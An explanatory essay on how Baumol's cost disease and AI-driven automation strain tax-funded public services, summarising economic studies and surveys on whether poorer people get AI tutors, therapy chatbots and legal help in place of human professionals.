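Taxes pay for much trust-intensive work, including teaching in state schools and the work of judges. In most rich countries, public budgets also cover most hospital care. One reason is that the need for care is uneven and hard to predict. A frail person may need ten years of help after they can no longer earn, while their neighbour needs none. Another reason is that schools and courts benefit people who do not use them.

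The cost disease is not in itself a reason for public funding. A post on ArtsJournal about the performing arts argues that governments don't subsidise a sector merely because its productivity changes slowly. If they have another reason to subsidise it, the subsidy probably has to rise over time.

Suppose the government in the example economy provides all care for free and pays the carers from a tax on wages. Before AI, 50 of the 100 workers are carers, so the tax takes half of everyone's pay. AI then makes tax preparers ten times as productive. If the government keeps 50 carers, it still needs half of everyone's pay, even though the country is much richer, because carers' wages have kept up with preparers'. If it employs 76 carers, as many as families would choose for themselves at a σ of 0.5, the tax rate rises to 76 percent.

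*The welfare state and Baumol's law* (Paldam, 2009) shows that an economy with Baumol's cost disease never reaches a steady state. If the government fixes taxes as a share of income, public services shrink towards zero as a share of real output. In the example, care falls from half of all units produced to about 9% (50 of 550). If the government instead fixes public services as a share of real output, taxes keep rising as a share of income.

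### Why higher taxes need not make anyone poorer

Workers in the example are better off after AI, even though the tax on their pay rises from 50 to 76 percent. Before AI, the half of a day's pay left after tax bought half a tax return. Now the remaining 24 percent buys 2.4 returns, and everyone gets about 50 percent more care. Working an extra day therefore buys almost five times as many returns as before.

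Baumol predicted in 1993 that the public sector would absorb an ever larger share of GDP, which could eventually push tax rates so high that raising them further would reduce revenue. In *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state*, Andersen and Kreiner (2016) prove a general result about whether a government could maintain its services without making anyone worse off.

Suppose national income is 100, of which the government takes 40 for public services and households spend 60 on manufactured goods. Productivity then rises by 10 percent in manufacturing but not in services. Wages rise by 10 percent in both sectors, so income rises to 110 and the same services cost 44. If the government raises taxes to 50, households can still buy the same 60 of goods. People work as much as before, because a given amount of work still leaves them with the same goods after tax. The government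 has 6 more than it needs to maintain services, which it can spend on improving them or return to taxpayers.

The surplus is always positive because revenue can grow in proportion to the whole economy, while the extra cost grows only in proportion to public spending. The average tax rate still has to rise, in this case from 40 to about 45 percent.

Andersen (2016) finds in *Does the public sector implode from Baumol's cost disease?* that at a fixed tax rate, public spending stays a constant share of GDP as manufacturing productivity rises. The share also has an upper limit when both the state and private firms provide services.

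These results describe what is possible if the government can adjust taxes at every income level to take back what people at that level gain. Andersen and Kreiner accept that real tax systems may be less flexible. They also assume that people with the same earning ability value public services equally. If a childless worker and a parent earn the same but value schools differently, a tax rise that is fair to one may leave the other worse off.

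Governments have raised taxes a great deal as countries have become richer. According to *The Baumol effect and the growth of Leviathan*, a working paper from the Danish think tank CEPOS, GDP per head is typically 7 to 10 times what it was in 1900, yet governments have grown relative to GDP, sometimes fastest when the economy was growing fastest. Baumol's mechanism is only one possible cause, since voters also wanted pensions and schools that had barely existed in 1900.

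### When machines earn more of the income

Andersen and Kreiner's model has no machines, so all the gains reach workers as wages, which governments can tax. The economists Spencer Bastani, Georg Graetz, Bernat Pla and Oskar Nordström Skans drop that assumption in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. They study countries that tax wages more heavily than capital income and use taxes to fund services such as health care and education, as most EU countries do.

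Their starting point is the government's budget, with everything measured as a fraction of value added, which is roughly GDP. Let s be spending on public services and w the labour share. With average EU tax rates for 2023, the deficit before interest payments is

s − 0.370w − 0.196(1 − w) − 0.196(1 − s) − other items

The first tax falls on wages, the second on income from capital and the third on private consumption. It is a coincidence that the last two rates are equal. The other items include remaining taxes, minus pensions and other spending. If these stay constant as a share of value added, the change in the deficit is

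1.196 × change in s − 0.174 × change in w

Public services can widen the deficit by taking a larger share of the economy. The deficit also widens when income moves from workers to the owners of capital, because the government loses 37 cents of tax on each euro that moves and gains less than 20.

To predict s and w, Bastani and colleagues divide the economy into a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defence, education, health and social work. Each sector combines many tasks, some of which machines can do. If I is the fraction of tasks that machines do, the cost of a unit of output is

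(cost of a task done by machine)^I × (wage)^(1 − I)

The estimate of each sector's level of automation, I, comes from the share of its income that goes to capital. Capital receives 54 percent of income in the market sector and 22 percent in public services, so public services depend much more on wages. If wages rose by 10 percent and the price of machines stayed the same, a unit of public services would cost 7.7 percent more and a unit of market output 4.5 percent more. Public services would become more expensive even if automation advanced equally in both sectors.

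In the model's benchmark scenario, AI lets machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the market sector and another 2.5 percent in public services. Automating a task initially cuts its cost by 20 percent. Firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price, so automation raises wages. The elasticity of substitution between public services and private consumption is 0.67, a value from research on 17 European countries.

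### A richer economy with a larger deficit

The effect on the budget depends on how the government responds. If it supplies as much of these services as households would buy at full cost, output grows by 12 percent, public services grow by 11.3 percent, and the deficit widens by 0.87 percent of value added.

Almost all of this comes from the shift in income from labour to capital. The labour share falls by about 4.5 points, and multiplying that by 0.174 gives 0.79 points. Total wages rise by only 2.8 percent while capital income rises by 23 percent, so tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy. The Baumol effect adds less than 0.1 points, because public services become only 1.5 percent more expensive relative to market goods, compared with a tenfold change in the example economy.

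If the government instead freezes the quantity of services, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 points. Spending on services falls by about 2 points as a share of value added, which more than offsets the lost tax. But private consumption grows by 17 percent, while schools and hospitals provide no more than before. Between the two cases, the government can expand services by 7.3 percent without changing the deficit.

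These are scenarios, not forecasts. A 5-point shift in the market sector is about as large as the whole fall in the global corporate labour share between 1975 and 2012. The 0.87 points would be about two-thirds of the spending increase that the European Commission expects from population ageing between 2022 and 2070. Bastani and colleagues assume that demand for public services grows in proportion to income. If people want to spend a larger share of their income on these services as they get richer, spending would rise more. Unemployment caused by AI, which the model leaves out, would also widen the deficit.

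The effect ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mainly because the gap between taxes on labour and capital is 7 points in Luxembourg and 29 in Slovakia.

The assumptions about capital matter more than those about services, as the table shows.

| Change in the deficit, in points of value added | Services follow demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | +0.87 | −1.54 |
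| No new capital | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own all new capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own all new capital and pay tax where it is used | +0.8 | +0.2 |

If firms cannot get more capital, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and wages fall by 9 to 10 percent instead of rising. This makes public services cheaper, so the deficit grows less, but the savings come from lower pay for workers such as nurses.

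Foreign ownership could be the most serious problem for Europe, because many of the AI systems that replace European workers may belong to American companies. In that case, the profits leave the country, and the government loses consumption tax as well as capital tax. The deficit then grows even if the government freezes services.

Governments could save on pensions and other cash benefits, which amount to 17.6 percent of value added. The benchmark assumes that these benefits grow as fast as the economy. Tying them to wages would cut their share by about 1.5 points, and tying them to prices would cut it by about 2 points. Either would more than cover the 0.87 points. But pensioners would receive less than in the benchmark. Pensions tied to wages would grow by only 2.8 percent, the same as workers' pay, while the economy grew by 12 percent. Pensions tied to prices would not grow at all in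 real terms.

Andersen and Kreiner's finding is compatible with that of Bastani and colleagues. Andersen and Kreiner let taxes rise and ask whether everyone can still be at least as well off, while Bastani and colleagues hold tax rates fixed and ask whether the government collects enough revenue. In the benchmark, the country is 12 percent richer and can afford the services, but most of the gain goes to people whom the government taxes less.

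### What governments can do

Modest changes could close the gap in the benchmark. If higher taxes had no effect on work, investment or spending, the government could close it by raising the tax on wages from 37.0 to about 38.8 percent, the tax on capital income from 19.6 to about 21.3 percent, or the tax on consumption from 19.6 to about 20.7 percent. It could instead charge users about 5 percent of what public services cost.

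A higher tax on wages is the easiest to collect because employers already deduct it. But it widens the gap between taxes on labour and capital, so the next round of automation would cost the budget more. A higher tax on capital narrows that gap and takes money from those who gain most. Opponents argue that investors might put their machines in other countries, and that having fewer machines would lower wages. Governments could avoid part of this problem by taxing unusually high profits, such as those an AI company earns because it has few rivals. This would not discourage ordinary investment, although the companies may be good at reporting their profits in other countries. A consumption tax reaches owners when they spend, but pensioners and the unemployed also pay it.

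User fees raise money from people who value a service, and a small charge may discourage unnecessary visits. But fees also charge people for being ill or having children, which public funding was meant to prevent. Exempting the poor would solve much of that problem but raise less money.

Governments may prefer to let services grow more slowly, at 7.3 percent instead of 11.3 in the benchmark. Nobody would lose a service they have now, but households would want more than the state provided, and those with money could buy the rest. In *Sustainable Social Spending and Stagnant Public Services*, Van der Ploeg (2007) expects productivity growth to raise taxes and public employment only if private goods are poor substitutes for public services, taxes have little effect on how much people work, and there are few dependents. Otherwise he expects private affluence beside public squalor.

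Colombier (2017), in *The inconsistency of Baumol's cost disease with a balanced budget rule*, argues that governments required to balance their budgets would have to either cut the services affected by cost disease or break the rule. A government can also obey the rule by raising taxes, so it faces this choice only where higher taxes are politically impossible.

The remaining option is to use AI in public services themselves. Bailey, Anttiroiko and Valkama (2016), in *Application of Baumol's Cost Disease to Public Sector Services*, argue that officials use the cost disease to excuse poor productivity and overlook substantial scope for improvement. Even so, Bastani and colleagues estimate that when machines take over 5 percent of market tasks, the deficit grows by 0.83 points if public services do not automate at all and by 0.92 points if they automate just as much. The deficit grows more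 in the second case because the extra automation moves more income from workers to lightly taxed capital, and because demand for services rises with output.

But that comparison makes automation look worse than it is, because households also get more services with it, 13.0 percent more instead of 9.7. If the government keeps the deficit unchanged, services can grow by 8.6 percent with automation and 6.0 percent without it. Automating public services therefore makes them more affordable, as long as the government does not spend more than it saves.

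AI that helps public workers without replacing them is even better for the budget. If AI lets a teacher prepare lessons faster and the school uses the time saved, schooling becomes somewhat cheaper and no income shifts from labor to capital.

### Do the poor get machines and the rich get people?

If public services fall short of what people want, the quality of the alternative depends on their income. Korchevskyi (2026), in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, predicts that every child will have an AI tutor, but only those whose parents can pay will have a human teacher. He founded a network of schools, so he has a stake in the value of teachers. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, has the opposite worry, that richer people and places use AI more and leave the rest behind.

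Both could be right, since a rich family can have a human tutor and the best software. A two-tier system in Korchevskyi's sense would exist if poorer people lost the human service they now have and got a machine instead. Getting a machine where they previously had nothing is different, and may be a gain even if the machine is a poor substitute for a person.

Poorer American teenagers rely more on chatbots for schoolwork. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* reports that one in five teenagers in households with incomes below $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7 percent in households earning $75,000 or more. The figures come from a survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. The survey does not show that the poorer teenagers had fewer teachers. They may have had less help at home, which richer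 parents provide themselves or pay for.

Heavy use of AI could hurt students. Korchevskyi describes an experiment with about a thousand Turkish secondary school students. Those who practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT later scored 17 percent lower in an exam without it than those who had practised without AI. He also notes that Sal Khan, who had promised every student a personal AI tutor, admitted this year that most students weren't using his. Korchevskyi thinks a teacher's main job is to make children want to learn. If he is right, free AI lessons would help motivated children most.

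The UK government is trying to use AI to narrow the gap in access to tutoring in England. It has promised schools AI tutoring tools by the end of 2027 for children whose families cannot afford private tutors (UK government, *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). Up to eight companies were due to begin testing tools in schools in summer 2026 (UK government, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). A critic quoted by Futurism described the plan as "AI for the poor, actual human teachers for the rich".

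That criticism is unfair to the plan as announced, because the tools are meant to supplement classroom teaching, and most of these pupils have no private tutor to lose. A better criticism is that the government cites research showing that one-to-one tutoring adds about five months of progress, but those studies tested human tutors, as Chantler-Hicks (2026) reports in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*. Becky Francis, who runs the foundation behind that research, says the evidence on AI tutoring is "in its infancy". It is also unclear how much human tutors will be involved. The critic would be right if a future government short of money cut human tutoring because the software exists.

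Therapy provides the strongest evidence that cost pushes people towards AI. In a February and March survey of 1,343 adults by KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, 30 percent of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14 percent of insured adults. Among people with incomes below $40,000 who had used AI for any health question, 32 percent said the cost of seeing a professional was a major reason. Uninsured people are also younger on average, and young people use AI more, so insurance explains only part of the difference.

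In the same survey, 42 percent of those who used AI for mental health said they had later followed up with a professional, which suggests that chatbots do not simply replace therapists. In the earlier example, one in ten would have been enough to make up for the therapist's lost clients, far less than 42 percent. However, some of those who followed up were probably already in treatment, and the margin of error is 8 points. Most of the rest may have had no human help, and KFF did not ask whether they would have found any without AI.

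The division by income is less clear in legal disputes. JUSTICE surveyed 3,287 people in the UK for *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). Of the 1,428 who had been in a dispute in the last two years, 233 had used a chatbot, often for housing, debt or employment problems that legal aid mostly does not cover. But chatbot users were more likely to have a job, and more likely to seek further help from Citizens Advice or a legal charity (New Law Journal, *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos*, 2026). Some already had a solicitor and used the chatbot to check the solicitor's work (Legal Futures, *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*).

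More people are going to court without lawyers in the United States. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of self-representation in federal civil cases, describes the main dispute over AI's effect. Optimists expect AI to let more people into court by making documents cheap to draft, while sceptics fear a two-tiered system in which access to court does not guarantee a remedy. A separate study of 1,600 federal filings by people without lawyers estimated that AI-generated text rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that software for detecting AI text is unreliable and that people should not be blamed for using the only help they can afford.

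Having a lawyer still seems to make a large difference. Frazier cites research in which people in American deportation cases were 35 percentage points less likely to be deported if they had a lawyer, though part of the gap may arise because lawyers choose stronger cases. He notes that landlords in housing courts hire lawyers but most tenants don't. A chatbot probably helps a tenant prepare, but the landlord's lawyer can use AI too.
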